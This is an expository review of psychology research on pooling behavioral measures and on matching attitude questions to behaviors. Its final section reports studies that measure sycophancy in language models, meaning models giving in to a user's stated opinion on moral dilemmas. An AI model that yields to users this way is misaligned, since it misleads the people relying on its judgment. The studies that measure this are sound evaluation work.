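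Most of these scales measure feelings, and even the ones about activity rely on what students said. A larger body of diary research comes closer to measuring behavior. *The Implications of Big Five Standing for the Distribution of Trait Manifestation in Behavior* (Fleeson and Gallagher, 2009) combined fifteen studies in which almost 500 people gave more than 20,000 reports of how they were acting at the time. Questionnaire scores for five broad personality traits, such as extraversion, correlated with people's average behavior at between .42 and .56.

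That is somewhat below the .60 or so of the earlier studies, and probably a better indication of what to expect from a personality questionnaire. The participants were still describing themselves. They had less to remember than Fishbein and Ajzen's students did, but someone who believes they are outgoing may describe an ordinary conversation as outgoing behavior. Phone records of calls and movements would avoid this problem, but researchers would again have to decide which acts to count, since a long call to a bank, for example, is not a good example of extraversion.

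### The case for aggregation in general

Rushton, Brainerd and Pressley argued that the same mistake was common in much of psychology. They surveyed twelve areas in which researchers had worried about negligible correlations. Besides moral character and attitudes, these included the stability of personality over time, the bond between infants and their parents, children's knowledge of their own memory, and emotionality in laboratory animals. In each area, they argued, researchers had often relied on one or two measurements and then attributed a weak correlation to the people or animals they studied, when it was largely due to the measurements.

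The animal research is helpful because rats do not describe their own behavior. If pooling also clarifies differences between animals, the benefit cannot come entirely from people trying to describe themselves consistently.

Rushton and colleagues were illustrating a principle, so their survey cannot show how often pooling makes little difference. Nor does it show that pooling would turn every weak correlation into a strong one. Suppose that in each of two studies, an attitude correlates .10 with the average single act. In the first, the acts correlate with each other at .03, and the attitude's correlation with their total could rise as high as .58. In the second, the acts correlate at .15, and adding more similar acts could not raise the correlation above .26. A researcher who records only one act per person cannot tell which situation applies.

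## When does pooling fail or mislead?

In 1982 the personality psychologists Walter Mischel and Philip Peake published *Beyond Déjà Vu in the Search for Cross-Situational Consistency*, which started a long dispute about what pooling can show. Mischel had argued in a 1968 book that people's behavior varies much more from one situation to another than trait theories implied. Many psychologists had answered that the studies he reviewed relied on too few observations, so he and Peake observed the same people many times.

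### Conscientious students at Carleton College

Mischel and Peake studied 63 students at Carleton College. They asked undergraduates there which behaviors, in which places, showed that a student was conscientious, so the list did not depend on a psychologist's idea of the trait. During the semester they repeatedly recorded the resulting 19 measures, such as attending class, handing in assignments on time and keeping a tidy room.

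This design made it possible to compare temporal stability (whether a student who hands in one assignment on time also hands in the next on time) with cross-situational consistency (whether that student also has a tidy room).

| Average correlation between | Single observations | Averages over repeated observations |
|---|---|---|
| The same behavior at different times | .29 | .65 |
| Different behaviors | .08 | .13 |

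Averaging more than doubled the temporal stability, but different behaviors remained almost unrelated (.13). Theodore Newcomb found nearly the same average correlation, about .14, when he followed 51 boys through 21 situations at a summer camp in the 1920s (Mischel, 2004, *Toward an Integrative Science of the Person*).

Observing the same behaviors more times would not have raised the correlation much. If the averaged measures had a reliability of about .65, correcting the observed correlation of .13 for attenuation gives .13/.65, or .20, as the correlation between two behaviors measured without error. Students who handed in their work on time were only slightly more likely than others to have tidy rooms.

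### What the critics replied

Epstein replied in *The stability of confusion* (1983) that Mischel and Peake had pooled the wrong thing, and Rushton, Brainerd and Pressley made a similar objection that year. Krahe explains in *Personality and Social Psychology* that Epstein had distinguished between pooling over people, situations, occasions and methods of measurement. Mischel and Peake had pooled over occasions, which gave them a precise score for each behavior. But measuring one behavior repeatedly does not sample a trait, just as attendance on twenty Sundays measures churchgoing rather than support for the church.

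On this view, a researcher has to add the different behaviors together to measure conscientiousness. With 19 behaviors that correlate at .13, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the total a reliability of .74. If Mischel and Peake had recorded another 19 behaviors of the same general kind, students' totals on the two lists would probably have correlated at about .74.

Mischel and Shoda (1995), in *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality*, accept that totals over enough situations can correlate very highly as long as the average correlation between situations is above zero, and that such totals reveal real differences between people. Mischel replied that psychologists had known this since Spearman and Brown, and that it did not address his question, which was whether someone who is conscientious in one situation is conscientious in another. Adding up the situations leaves the correlation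 between them at .13 and hides how each person's behavior varies from one situation to another.

Krahe reports that Conley in 1984, and Paunonen and Jackson in 1985, reanalyzed the Carleton data and found substantially higher consistency than Mischel and Peake had. Peake and Mischel replied to Conley in *Getting lost in the search for large coefficients* (1984). Krahe concluded that stability and consistency are more closely related than Mischel and Peake had suggested, and that pooling can improve the evidence for both.

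Gifford (1982), which Krahe also describes, supports the critics' distinction between repeating one behavior and sampling several. A personality scale for affiliativeness, the tendency to seek out other people's company, correlated more strongly with a total across different friendly behaviors than with repeated observations of one such behavior.

Mischel and Peake showed that conscientious behaviors correlate only weakly, and that measurement error is not the main reason. Their critics were also right that many weakly correlated behaviors can add up to a reliable total. The two questions were easy to confuse because "consistency" had come to mean both the correlation between two behaviors and the correlation between the totals of two long lists of behaviors.

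The figure of .74 does not show that the total measures conscientiousness, because it could partly reflect how much free time the students had.

### Patterns that disappear in an average

Suppose two children are equally aggressive overall. One is well above average in aggression when an adult tells him off but ordinary when another child invites him to play. The other shows the opposite pattern. Their totals across both situations are the same, although a camp counselor would need to treat them quite differently.

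Averaging such differences loses information only if they are more than chance. Mischel and Shoda argue that many of them are stable "if... then..." patterns, in which a particular child does X if A happens but Y if B happens. Their main evidence is a study of children aged 7 to 13 at a residential summer camp that treated behavior problems.

The researchers first asked children and staff to describe particular children at the camp, and noted the conditions included in the descriptions, such as "when someone teases him about his glasses." The answers differed mainly in whether the encounter was pleasant or unpleasant and whether it involved an adult or another child. The researchers chose five situations to cover these differences: a peer teasing or threatening the child, a peer making a friendly approach, an adult praising the child, an adult giving a warning, and an adult imposing a time-out.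 Observers then watched each child for an average of 167 hours over six weeks.

For each situation, the researchers calculated how far each child's aggression was above or below the camp average. This removed the effect of the situation itself, since most children are more aggressive when teased than when praised. They then divided each child's encounters into two sets, made a profile of the five scores for each set, and correlated the two profiles. A correlation ignores the overall height of a profile, so being equally aggressive everywhere would not raise it. If a child's variation across situations were random, the correlations would average zero.

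The stability of these patterns averaged .47 for verbal aggression, .41 for compliance, .28 for whining and .19 for friendly or helpful talk, all significantly above zero. The pattern for verbal aggression was just as stable (.48) across the three unpleasant situations alone, so its stability did not depend on the difference between pleasant and unpleasant encounters. The stability for whining fell to .08 across those three situations.

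These correlations are moderate, except the one for helpful talk, which is weak. Mischel acknowledges that much of the variation between situations was still noise. Children referred for behavior problems may also have more distinctive patterns than other children. But a total over all five situations would have discarded these profiles entirely, including the part that recurred.

The camp study also depended on aggregation. Each point in a child's profile is an average over repeated encounters of one type, because the response to a single warning would have been too noisy to reveal anything. Mischel and Shoda therefore disagree with Epstein about what to pool across. Of the four elements, they keep context specific and average over time.

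Pooling has been compared to studying climate rather than weather. Knowing that San Francisco is generally cooler and wetter than Los Angeles is useful, but a meteorologist who studied only averages would give up on forecasting and learn little about what makes the weather change.

Mischel and Shoda also returned to the Carleton students. Those who had described themselves as consistently conscientious were no more consistent across situations than those who had called themselves variable. But their profiles were more stable, with an average correlation near .5, compared with near zero for the others. Students who call themselves consistent may mean that they behave in a recognizable way in each kind of situation. With 63 students split into two groups, the result is only suggestive.

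### Some things pool better than others

Diener and Larsen designed their six-week diary study partly to find out whether consistency depends on the response and the situation. The students noted what they were doing at each alarm, so Diener and Larsen could compare each student's average in company with the same student's average when alone. They could make the same comparison between new and familiar situations, and between work and recreation.

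The first three columns of figures below are correlations between averages, each based on roughly 19 to 57 reports per student. The last column gives Diener and Larsen's estimates of the correlation between single reports, one from each situation, corrected for unreliable measurement.

| Response | In company and alone | New and familiar | Work and recreation | Single reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
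| Satisfaction with life | .92 | .96 | .97 | .44 to .70 |
| Negative feeling | .70 | .80 | .74 | .13 to .19 |
| Positive feeling | .58 | .67 | .70 | .08 to .11 |
| Physical activity | .11 | .58 | .47 | .01 to .08 |
| Productivity | .29 | .56 | .16 | .01 to .06 |
| Sociability | .10 | .15 | .01 | .00 to .01 |

Pooling worked very well for feelings, whose averages correlated at .58 or more, but for physical activity the result depended on which situations were compared. Students who were more active than others in new situations tended to be more active in familiar ones, but activity in company was almost unrelated to activity alone. For example, someone who plays basketball with friends every afternoon may be inactive when alone in the evening.

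Pooling fails most clearly for sociability. Diener and Larsen found that students' average sociability was fairly reliable within each situation, with averages from odd and even days correlating at .74 in company and .75 alone. But students' averages in company correlated at only .10 with their averages alone, so a single average across both situations would not describe a student's sociability in either.

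The same data are evidence against treating stability and consistency as entirely separate, as Mischel and Peake tended to. Across 32 self-ratings, the ones that were more stable over time were also much more consistent across situations (r = .81). The same factors apparently keep life satisfaction steady from week to week and between work and leisure.

People also differ in how consistently they respond. In the diary study, students whose responses changed little between one pair of situations tended to change little between the others. In an extreme example from Epstein's diary data, the reliability of pleasant emotions was .95 for one student and .13 for another. A monthly average describes the first student's moods well but the second's poorly.

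### Pooling that advocates advise against

Supporters of aggregation never recommended combining measures indiscriminately. Epstein warned in his 1980 article that inappropriate aggregation can lose information and reduce both reliability and validity.

The simplest way to make pooling fail is to include poor items. If a researcher added five items, unrelated to the church or to one another, to the earlier five-act church total, the total's reliability as a measure of support for the church would fall from .47 to .29, and its correlation with the attitude would fall from .35 to .28.

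Researchers can also pool items that seem related to them but are unrelated for the people in the study. Krahe, in *Situation cognition and coherence in personality*, recounts Allport's 1937 criticism of Hartshorne and May, who treated lying and stealing as two signs of dishonesty. In Krahe's example, a child with plenty of pocket money may lie to escape punishment but have no reason to steal. The child is inconsistent only if one assumes that the two acts belong together. The psychologist Daryl Bem later made the same point, writing that low correlations show that the people studied and the investigator disagree about which behaviors go together.

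Pooling behaviors cannot create a connection between them. Moskowitz (1982) observed five dominant behaviors and five dependent behaviors in children over eight weeks. For dominance, the total of four behaviors predicted the fifth better than any one of the four did. The dependent behaviors were barely correlated with each other even after pooling, so a single score for "dependency" would have had little meaning.

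Monson and colleagues argued in 1982 that a long index may produce a high correlation only because a longer list is more likely to include at least one predictable act. They showed that when a set already contains such an act, adding others does not raise the correlation. Weigel and Newman's environmental study suggests that this is not the whole explanation, since the full index had a higher correlation (.62) than any of its three parts (.50 at best). The objection is easy to check, so a researcher who reports an index should also report the correlation for its best single item.

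Advocates also see little point in pooling when one response is already strong and stable. Epstein acknowledged that some events involve people so deeply that their effect outweighs incidental circumstances. In his diary study, measures of how readily students discharged tension correlated at .81 from one day to the next, while measures of self-punishment correlated at -.04. Averaging two days would raise the tension measure's reliability only to about .90, and adding weaker responses could easily lower it.

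Pooling ratings also adds little when each one already summarizes many observations. A roommate who rates a student's tidiness in May is drawing on months of shared living, so a second rating a week later adds hardly any new information about the room. Comparing the roommate's rating with a single inspection also can't show that ratings are inherently better than observation, because the rating rests on far more evidence.

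Diener and Larsen point out a related problem with comparing correlations across studies, which is that a correlation can be large because the relation is strong or because the researcher pooled more observations. Suppose one attitude correlates .46 with a total over twenty acts, and another correlates .30 with a single act. The first correlation is larger, but if the twenty acts correlate .15 with one another, the first attitude correlates only .20 with a typical act. Diener and Larsen recommend converting pooled correlations to their single-observation equivalents before comparing them, as they did in their own study.

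### The next act is still hard to predict

Suppose two neighbors, Anna and Ben, help on 60% and 40% of the occasions when someone asks them, and each occasion is independent of the others. If each gets 100 requests, the chance that Anna helps more often than Ben is over 99%. On the next request to each, the chance that Anna helps and Ben does not is 36%, the chance that Ben helps and Anna does not is 16%, and the chance that they do the same thing is 48%.

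An observer can be almost certain which of two people is more helpful and still have little idea what either will do tomorrow, because chance events such as a headache or a late bus can also affect what a person does on any one day.

The Carleton data show the same contrast. A total over the 19 behaviors would correlate at about .74 with a total over 19 similar behaviors, but at only about .31 with a single new behavior, even if Mischel and Peake averaged that behavior over repeated occasions. Of 100 students in the upper half on the total, about 60 would also be in the upper half on the new behavior. The new behavior would be even harder to predict if they observed it only once.

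For this reason, Diener and Larsen write that high correlations between averages do not make personality any better at explaining individual responses. A college deciding whom to admit can reasonably care about a student's conduct over four years, but a professor who needs one student to unlock the laboratory at eight on Monday would learn more from that student's record of early appointments than from a general score for conscientiousness.

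### Rare acts that matter a great deal

In an average, each act makes only a small contribution to the total, so averaging is a poor way to judge someone if one act matters more than all the others. Suppose an auditor reviews 1,000 tasks by each of two bookkeepers. One files 20 receipts late and does the rest correctly. The other steals a client's savings in one task and does the other 999 perfectly. If the auditor scores each task as right or wrong, the thief scores higher than the careless bookkeeper, 99.9% to 98.0%.

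The auditor could give the theft more weight, but it would have to count more than twenty times as much as a late receipt before the thief's score fell below the careless bookkeeper's. No statistical procedure can determine that weight, because it depends on how bad the auditor thinks theft is.

Researchers often try to improve an index by dropping items that correlate weakly with the rest. This makes the problem worse, because a very rare act cannot correlate strongly with common ones. With a list of dishonest acts, a researcher might drop embezzlement but keep the item about taking pens home from the office.

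Even an unpooled record may miss a rare act. If a bookkeeper steals in an average of one task in 1,000, an auditor who checks 100 tasks at random has about a 90% chance of finding no theft. The auditor would need to check about 3,000 tasks to have a 95% chance of catching at least one. If an auditor checks 300 tasks and finds no theft, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 1 in 100.

These calculations assume that the tasks the auditor sees are like the ones the auditor does not see. A bookkeeper who steals only when nobody is checking could pass any number of supervised tasks. This is an "if... then..." pattern of the kind Mischel and Shoda describe, and a total over supervised tasks alone will never reveal it. Evidence on rare acts can also be scarce. In their camp study, only one child all summer responded to an adult's praise with physical aggression, so the researchers could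 not calculate how stable that pattern was.

Common lapses may not help predict grave ones either. Late receipts may come from a heavy workload and theft from gambling debts, so the two need not go together. A thief may even keep unusually neat records to avoid attention. The auditor should therefore report thefts separately from the average, state how many opportunities for theft the review covered, and make sure these include some where the bookkeeper did not expect a check.

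## Is the matching rule more than a truism?

In Davidson and Jaccard's survey, the best predictor of whether a woman took the pill was how she felt about taking it during the next two years. A skeptic could call this obvious. Other skeptics doubt that anyone can test the principle of compatibility fairly, or suspect that the high correlations come from the questionnaires themselves.

### Questions that nearly repeat the behavior

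As a question gets closer to "Will you do it?", the answer predicts behavior better but explains it less. Attitudes toward voting for a candidate predicted British votes very well (r = .85), but a party that wants to know why it lost learns little from hearing that people disliked the idea of voting for it. Schulze and Wittmann quote the psychologists Millar and Tesser, who wrote in 1992 that the principle is "not very exciting from a psychological point of view."

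The matching rule is more than a truism, because a question can meet the definition of a match and still correlate weakly with behavior. Schwartz's question about reading to blind pupils closely matched the later request, yet after six months answers to it correlated with volunteering at only .13. Results also varied widely in a study by Beck and Ajzen of cheating, shoplifting and lying, which Armitage and Conner (2001) describe in *Efficacy of the Theory of Planned Behaviour*. The variables in Ajzen's theory explained between 12% and 55% of the variance in what people reported doing over the next six months.

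The complaint also applies to only half of the rule. When Fishbein and Ajzen's students rated religion in general, they were not restating whether they prayed before meals or had done any of the other 99 behaviors on the list, but their attitudes still correlated at .63 with their total score across all 100.

Wittmann extended the rule from attitudes to any predictor and outcome, requiring the two to be equally broad and to cover the same content. He called this "Brunswik symmetry," after the psychologist Egon Brunswik. A test of general intelligence, for example, should predict a student's grade average better than it predicts the mark on one geometry quiz. In this form the principle is a rule of measurement, like the rule that noisy measures correlate weakly, and neither rule is meant to explain why people do things such as go to church.

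A harder question is whether the answers help cause the behavior. A barometer predicts rain, but moving its needle does not change the weather. Stated intentions might likewise predict behavior without causing it, and correlations cannot rule this out. *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (2006) therefore combined 47 experiments in which researchers had strengthened some people's intentions and compared their later behavior with that of a control group. On average, the treatments raised intentions by about two thirds of a standard deviation and changed behavior by about one third. Intentions therefore seem to affect behavior, although some treatments may also have changed it in other ways, such as by teaching a skill. The experiments also concern intentions, which are one step closer to behavior than attitudes are.

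In 1996 Ajzen proposed a reason why matching works. He and Sexton developed the idea in 1999, conceding that the original principle had paid little attention to psychological mechanisms. They suggest that an attitude predicts an act when the same beliefs come to mind while people report the attitude and while they act. Someone asked about "the church" may think of hymns and charity, but on Sunday morning think about sleep and parking. A question about attending this Sunday brings sleep and parking to mind while the person is answering. If this is right, even a perfectly worded question will fail to predict behavior when people think about different things while answering and while acting. Consistent with this, Millar and Tesser found that attitudes predicted behavior well when people focused on their feelings both times or on their reasons both times, and poorly when they switched.

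### Excuses after the fact

No question matches a behavior perfectly, so a researcher can always attribute a weak correlation to some difference between them. The attitude question may have left out the day of the week, or the real target of the behavior may have been the neighbor collecting for the Heart Fund. No result can count against the principle if strong correlations are taken as support for it and weak ones are taken to show only that the measures did not match.

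The remedy is to judge the match before seeing the result, which takes a lot of work. Schulze and Wittmann's three raters studied a manual on the principle and a second manual of scoring rules, with practice questions similar to those in the studies but not taken from them. The raters first scored how specific each measure was on each of the four elements, then how well two measures matched. They ignored questions that contributed little to a measure's score. Since they did not know the results, they could not adjust their ratings to excuse a failure.

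Even so, some decisions had no objective answer. For example, an attitude question might mention no setting while the belief questions mentioned several. The raters then had to decide whether those settings together were broad enough to match an unspecified one. They sometimes disagreed and settled it by discussion.

This stricter test gave the principle only weak support, because the differences were in the predicted direction but too small to be significant. The result counts against the claim that a better match always helps noticeably. It also shows that the principle can do badly in a fair test, which would be impossible if it were only an excuse.

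Comparing several questions about one behavior makes it harder to explain away a failed prediction. Anyone can see, without knowing the correlations, that a question about "using birth control pills" matches taking the pill more closely than one about "birth control" does. The principle then predicts how the questions will rank, and it would have been wrong if the vaguer question had predicted the behavior better. A researcher who blames a failure on a mismatch can test that explanation by writing a question that matches more closely, predicting that it will do better, and trying it on new people.

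### Shared wording and self-reports

People often answer matched questions on the same page, in the same format and with nearly the same words. Some people tick the ends of every scale, and some feel obliged to say they intend to exercise because they have just called it enjoyable. Suppose these tendencies account for 10% of the variance in each of two measures whose other parts correlate at .40. The observed correlation will be .9 × .40 + .10, or .46.

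In *The Theory of Planned Behavior Without Compatibility?*, Kaiser, Schultz and Scheuthle (2007) pressed this objection with two surveys of a total of 1,394 volunteers. They found that the usual way of measuring the parts of Ajzen's theory mixes real relations with bias from the method, and concluded that such studies cannot establish what causes a behavior. But when they removed the bias and used broader, aggregated measures, the parts of the theory were still related in the expected ways.

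Self-reported behavior raises the same worry. Armitage and Conner combined 185 studies of Ajzen's theory. Intentions and perceived control explained 31% of the variance in behavior when people reported it themselves and 21% when researchers observed it or used records. These figures correspond to correlations of about .56 and .46, so most of the relation remains when behavior is not self-reported.

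Some cases are much worse than the average, though. Armitage and Conner also describe a 1988 study by Hessing, Elffers and Weigel, who compared what taxpayers said about evading tax with official documents. Attitudes correlated with what people said they had done but not with the documents, even though the researchers took great care to keep the answers anonymous. Researchers relying on self-reports alone would have concluded that attitudes predicted tax evasion.

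Tax evasion is illegal, so people have more reason to misreport it than to misreport recycling. In Beck and Ajzen's study, people's tendency to give socially desirable answers explained 5% of the variance in their intentions to cheat, shoplift or lie. For behavior that people have reason to misreport, a matched correlation from a questionnaire alone is weak evidence.

The best evidence against the objection comes from studies in which the researchers recorded the behavior themselves. In the Sierra Club study, for example, attitudes toward the club predicted real commitments to help much better than attitudes toward the environment did. The researchers measured both attitudes with questionnaires, so a general habit of ticking the ends of scales could not easily explain the difference.

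### How a general attitude can still matter

Ajzen and Fishbein argue that a general attitude can affect behavior indirectly, even if the attitude toward an act is the best predictor of that act. A general attitude affects what a person believes about a particular act and how much the person values its consequences. These beliefs and values form the attitude toward the act, which affects the intention and then the behavior.

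Their theory gives a formula for the middle step. For each consequence that comes to mind, the formula multiplies how likely the person thinks it is by how good or bad it would be, then adds up the products. The table applies the formula to two hospital employees, Maria and Paul, who care equally about clean air and are considering taking the bus to work next week. Likelihood runs from 0 to 1 and value from -3 to 3.

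| Consequence of taking the bus | Maria | Paul |
|---|---|---|
| Less pollution | .9 × 3 = 2.7 | .9 × 3 = 2.7 |
| A crowded, tiring trip | .2 × -2 = -0.4 | .8 × -2 = -1.6 |
| Getting home too late to collect a child | .1 × -3 = -0.3 | .9 × -3 = -2.7 |
| **Attitude toward taking the bus** | **2.0** | **-1.6** |

Their concern for the environment favors the bus equally for both. Paul still dislikes the idea because his bus is crowded and arrives after the daycare closes. Crowding and daycare hours wouldn't matter for a different act, such as buying recycled paper, so the two would probably agree on it. A general attitude should therefore be weakly related to each of many separate acts and more strongly related to their total, as Weigel and Newman found.

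The account also makes a more exact prediction. If a general attitude affects an act only through the attitude toward the act, its correlation with the act should equal its correlation with the specific attitude multiplied by the specific attitude's correlation with the act. In the British voting study, attitude toward the candidate correlated .51 with the vote, and attitude toward voting for the candidate correlated .85 with it. The two attitudes should therefore correlate at .51/.85, or .60. A much lower figure would mean that liking a candidate also affects the vote by some other route. A much higher one would mean that some other influence offsets part of the effect of liking the candidate. Noise in the measure of the specific attitude complicates the test, because it can make the general attitude appear to have an effect of its own.

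The evidence for the separate steps is reasonably good. Schwartz's specific question predicted volunteering best among students whose general attitudes had stayed steady, which fits the first step. For the last steps, Bagozzi, Yi and Baumgartner (1990), in *The Level of Effort Required for Behaviour*, assigned 166 business students to conditions in which an act took more or less effort. When the act took a lot of effort, attitudes affected behavior only through intentions, as the theory predicts.

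The formula for combining beliefs has done less well. In Schulze and Wittmann's data, adding likelihoods and values explained 40% of the variance in attitudes, and multiplying them, as the theory requires, added only three percentage points. Separating different kinds of consequences, such as money and morality, raised the figure to 51%. People seem to base their attitudes on the consequences they expect, but perhaps not by multiplying and adding as in Maria's column. The beliefs and attitudes also came from the same questionnaires, so we can't tell which produced the other, and Paul may have decided that he hates the bus before he thought of reasons.

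### Attitudes as willingness to bear costs

The American psychologist Donald Campbell proposed a different view in 1963, and the psychologist Florian Kaiser has developed it since the late 1990s. On this view, a person does not need a separate attitude toward each act. Acts that serve the same cause differ in difficulty, which can mean the effort, time or money they take or the disapproval they draw from other people. A person's attitude shows in how much difficulty the person will accept.

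Campbell had in mind a perfect ladder of acts, known as a Guttman scale, in which anyone who does a hard act also does every easier one. Real people are less orderly. Kaiser therefore uses the Rasch model, in which attitude and difficulty determine only the probability (p) of an act:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = attitude − difficulty

The left side is the logarithm of the odds. Each extra unit of attitude multiplies the odds of every act by about 2.7, and each extra unit of difficulty divides them by the same factor.

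Kaiser and Gutscher (2003), in *The Proposition of a General Version of the Theory of Planned Behavior*, surveyed 895 Swiss residents and measured an act's difficulty by how few people did it. The table uses four acts from the survey and, for simplicity, assumes that a typical person's chance of doing each act equals the share of the sample who did it. Lena is one unit more in favor of protecting the environment than that typical person, and Jonas is one unit less.

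| Act | Share who did it | Lena's chance | Jonas's chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recycling paper | 98.7% | 99.5% | 96.5% |
| Not driving to or in the city | 57.1% | 78% | 33% |
| Staying under 100 km/h on freeways | 22.0% | 43% | 9% |
| Telling people off for harming the environment | 16.5% | 35% | 7% |

Suppose Lena recycles her newspapers and leaves her car at home, but says nothing when a neighbor throws bottles in the trash. By this model, she has a 65% chance of keeping quiet, so she is doing what someone with her attitude will most likely do, though a critic might call her a hypocrite. It would be much stranger if she told off her neighbor and threw away her own newspapers, which has a chance of less than 2 in 1,000.

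The same reasoning explains why the answers from LaPiere's hotels and restaurants were more hostile than their behavior, which the principle of compatibility leaves open. Nearly all the places that refused by mail had done the easy act of prejudice but not the hard one, turning the couple away in person. A place that turned the couple away and then wrote that Chinese guests were welcome would have been inconsistent. Kaiser, Byrka and Hartig make the general claim in a 2010 article on Campbell's paradigm, where they call gaps between attitudes and behavior "empirical chimeras."

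This account needs far fewer numbers than Ajzen and Fishbein's. For 895 people and six acts, it needs 895 attitudes and six difficulties, or 901 numbers, while measuring each person's attitude toward each act takes 5,370. But it assumes that each act is about equally difficult for everyone. Kaiser and Gutscher's sample included people from Zurich and from rural villages, and doing without a car is probably easier where trams run every few minutes. An outspoken person may also find it easier to tell off a neighbor than to drive slowly. Still, only 43 of the 895 people had patterns of behavior that clearly did not fit the model, so such exceptions may be less of a problem than one would guess, at least in this sample.

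Difficulty can also become an excuse. If few people do something, a researcher can always call it difficult, although people may just not know that it helps the environment. Kaiser and Wilson (2019), in *The Campbell Paradigm as a Behavior-Predictive Reinterpretation of the Classical Tripartite Model*, deal with this by requiring researchers to predict how behaviors rank in difficulty and then check that ranking against the data.

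Kaiser and Wilson also respond to a charge of circularity that worried Campbell himself. Lena's attitude cannot explain her recycling if her recycling is the evidence for the attitude. They propose measuring the attitude with one set of responses and using it to predict others. As an illustration, they combined 44 reactions to Ronald Reagan and Walter Mondale, from a survey of 2,257 people before the 1984 American presidential election, into a single scale running from pro-Mondale to pro-Reagan. Knowing people's scores raised the chance of correctly identifying the vote they later reported from 58% to 87%.

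Separating the two sets of responses removes the circularity, but the election is an easy test because Ajzen and Fishbein would also expect general feelings about two candidates to predict a choice between them. Kaiser and Wilson did not predict the order of the 44 reactions, so the example leaves out the most distinctive part of Campbell's idea.

The deeper disagreement is about what an attitude is. Ajzen and Fishbein treat it as one cause of behavior among several. Kaiser, Byrka and Hartig call the relation "axiomatic rather than causal," meaning that accepting difficulties for the sake of a goal is part of having the attitude. Skeptics who find the matching rule too close to a truism should find this view even closer to one. It can still be factually wrong, for example if groups of people differ in which behaviors are harder than others.

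### Do hard acts weaken the relation?

Researchers have disagreed about how the difficulty of a behavior affects its correlation with attitude. The correlation might be higher for hard acts, because only committed people do them, or lower, because obstacles stop even the committed. It might instead be highest for moderately difficult acts, where attitude can decide whether a person acts. Kaiser and Schultz (2009), in *The Attitude-Behavior Relationship*, compared these possibilities using five surveys on the environment. The average correlation was .54 and did not depend on difficulty overall, although it was lower for extremely easy and extremely hard acts. They concluded that these lower correlations were probably due to the method.

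Arithmetic alone can produce such dips. Suppose attitude correlates .60 with people's underlying readiness to do an act, whether the act is easy or hard, and both follow a bell curve. If half of the people do the act, attitude will correlate about .48 with a yes-or-no record of it. For telling people off, which 16.5% of the Swiss sample did, the correlation will be about .40. For recycling paper, it will be only about .18, because nearly everyone does it and the record hardly varies.

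*Which behaviors do attitudes predict?*, a meta-analysis of 797 studies, found a clearer effect of circumstances. The correlation between attitudes and behavior was .41 when social pressure and difficulty were average, but .30 when both were one standard deviation above average. Attitudes therefore accounted for about 9% of the variance in behavior instead of 17%, a drop of nearly half.

The two findings conflict less than they seem. The meta-analysis covered many more kinds of behavior, and its figure of .30 combines difficulty with social pressure, which Kaiser and Schultz did not examine. Pressure can weaken the relation between attitude and behavior even when an act is easy, since people who dislike the church may attend every week to please their families. Some of the drop could also occur because very rare or very common acts vary little between people, which limits how strongly they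 can correlate with attitudes. To find out how much, researchers would need to record how often or how intensively people do each act, so that the measure still varies when nearly everyone does it at least once.

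## Do matched questions predict what language models do?

Researchers now give psychological questionnaires to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A model can fill in a questionnaire in seconds, but testing how it behaves with stubborn users or risky decisions may take thousands of trials. If the answers predicted the behavior, developers could find some problems with less testing before releasing a model.

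### Broad traits and single tasks

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, tested this mainly with the Big Five, the most widely used description of personality, which covers openness to new ideas, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency to worry and get upset). They gave 12 models a questionnaire on self-control and a Big Five questionnaire with 44 statements that complete the phrase "I see myself as someone who...", such as "is talkative" or "worries a lot." The models then did tasks adapted from psychology experiments, including a gambling game and moral dilemmas on which a user disagreed with them.

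About 24% of the associations between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52% ran in the direction that studies of people would suggest, such as more agreeable models giving in to users more often, compared with 50% expected by chance. A consistently reversed association could still help predict behavior, but the directions varied across models and tasks. Only the largest model in the Qwen family matched the human directions clearly more often than chance (82%).

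This weak relation need not be peculiar to language models. Big Five statements mention no particular action or setting, so the principle of compatibility predicts that answers to them will correlate only weakly with specific behaviors, in people as well as in language models. In people, correlations between broad traits and specific behaviors rarely exceed .20.

### Questions about the next 20 rounds

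Largely the same team took up the objection the following year. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, gave 11 models both the Big Five and a questionnaire based on Ajzen's theory of planned behavior, with questions written for each of four tasks:

- In a card game, the model chose how many of 32 cards to flip in each of 20 rounds. Most cards added points, but a loss card wiped out the round's gains and carried a penalty.
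- To measure sycophancy, the tendency to give in to a user's opinion, the researchers presented 52 moral dilemmas twice. The second time, the user suggested the opposite of the model's first answer.
- To measure honesty, they asked 30 factual questions and had the model rate its confidence in each answer, then rate it again.
- To measure implicit bias, they had the model sort words such as "peace" and "violence" between two groups, such as Black and White.

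One item for the card game began "I intend to follow a loss-averse strategy consistently" and then named the game and the next 20 rounds. The model rated its agreement from 1 to 7. Other items asked whether the strategy was sensible, whether the model felt an outside expectation to follow it, and whether it was able to do so.

These items specify an action (following a strategy), a target (the cards), a context (the game) and a time (the next 20 rounds). They don't specify an amount, so five cards might count as cautious for one model and twelve for another. Asking how many cards the model would flip would have matched the behavior more closely, which is also why Rhodes and colleagues let students fill in how often they would enjoy exercising.

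Each matched questionnaire came in two versions about different strategies. The card game versions covered avoiding losses and seeking gains, and the dilemma versions covered independent judgment and deferring to the user when uncertain. The researchers then scored how closely the model's behavior followed the strategy in the questions. The task instructions never mentioned a strategy or asked the model to be consistent.

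In half of the comparison, the model did the task after the questionnaire, in the same conversation. In the other half, it did the task in a new conversation that included nothing from the questionnaire.

| Task | Matched questions, same conversation | Matched questions, separate conversations | Best Big Five trait, same conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game | .22 | .12 | .06 |
| Sycophancy | .47 | −.07 | .06 |
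| Honesty | .67 | .53 | .07 |
| Implicit bias | −.59 | −.66 | −.03 |

Excluding implicit bias, the average correlation between matched questions and behavior in the same conversation was .40. That average includes two correlations per task, while the table shows only the stronger one. A correlation of .40 is not far below the roughly .47 typically found between people's intentions and their behavior. The Big Five predicted almost nothing. Only 3 of its 88 correlations with behavior were significant, fewer than chance would normally produce, and 2 of those 3 were in the wrong direction.

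This seems to fit the principle of compatibility, but the results from separate conversations are harder to reconcile with it. The questions were just as specific there, yet the correlation for sycophancy disappeared. Across the tasks, only 2 of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, still had a clearly positive correlation. Qwen 235B's correlation, one of the highest in a shared conversation, fell from .72 to −.14.

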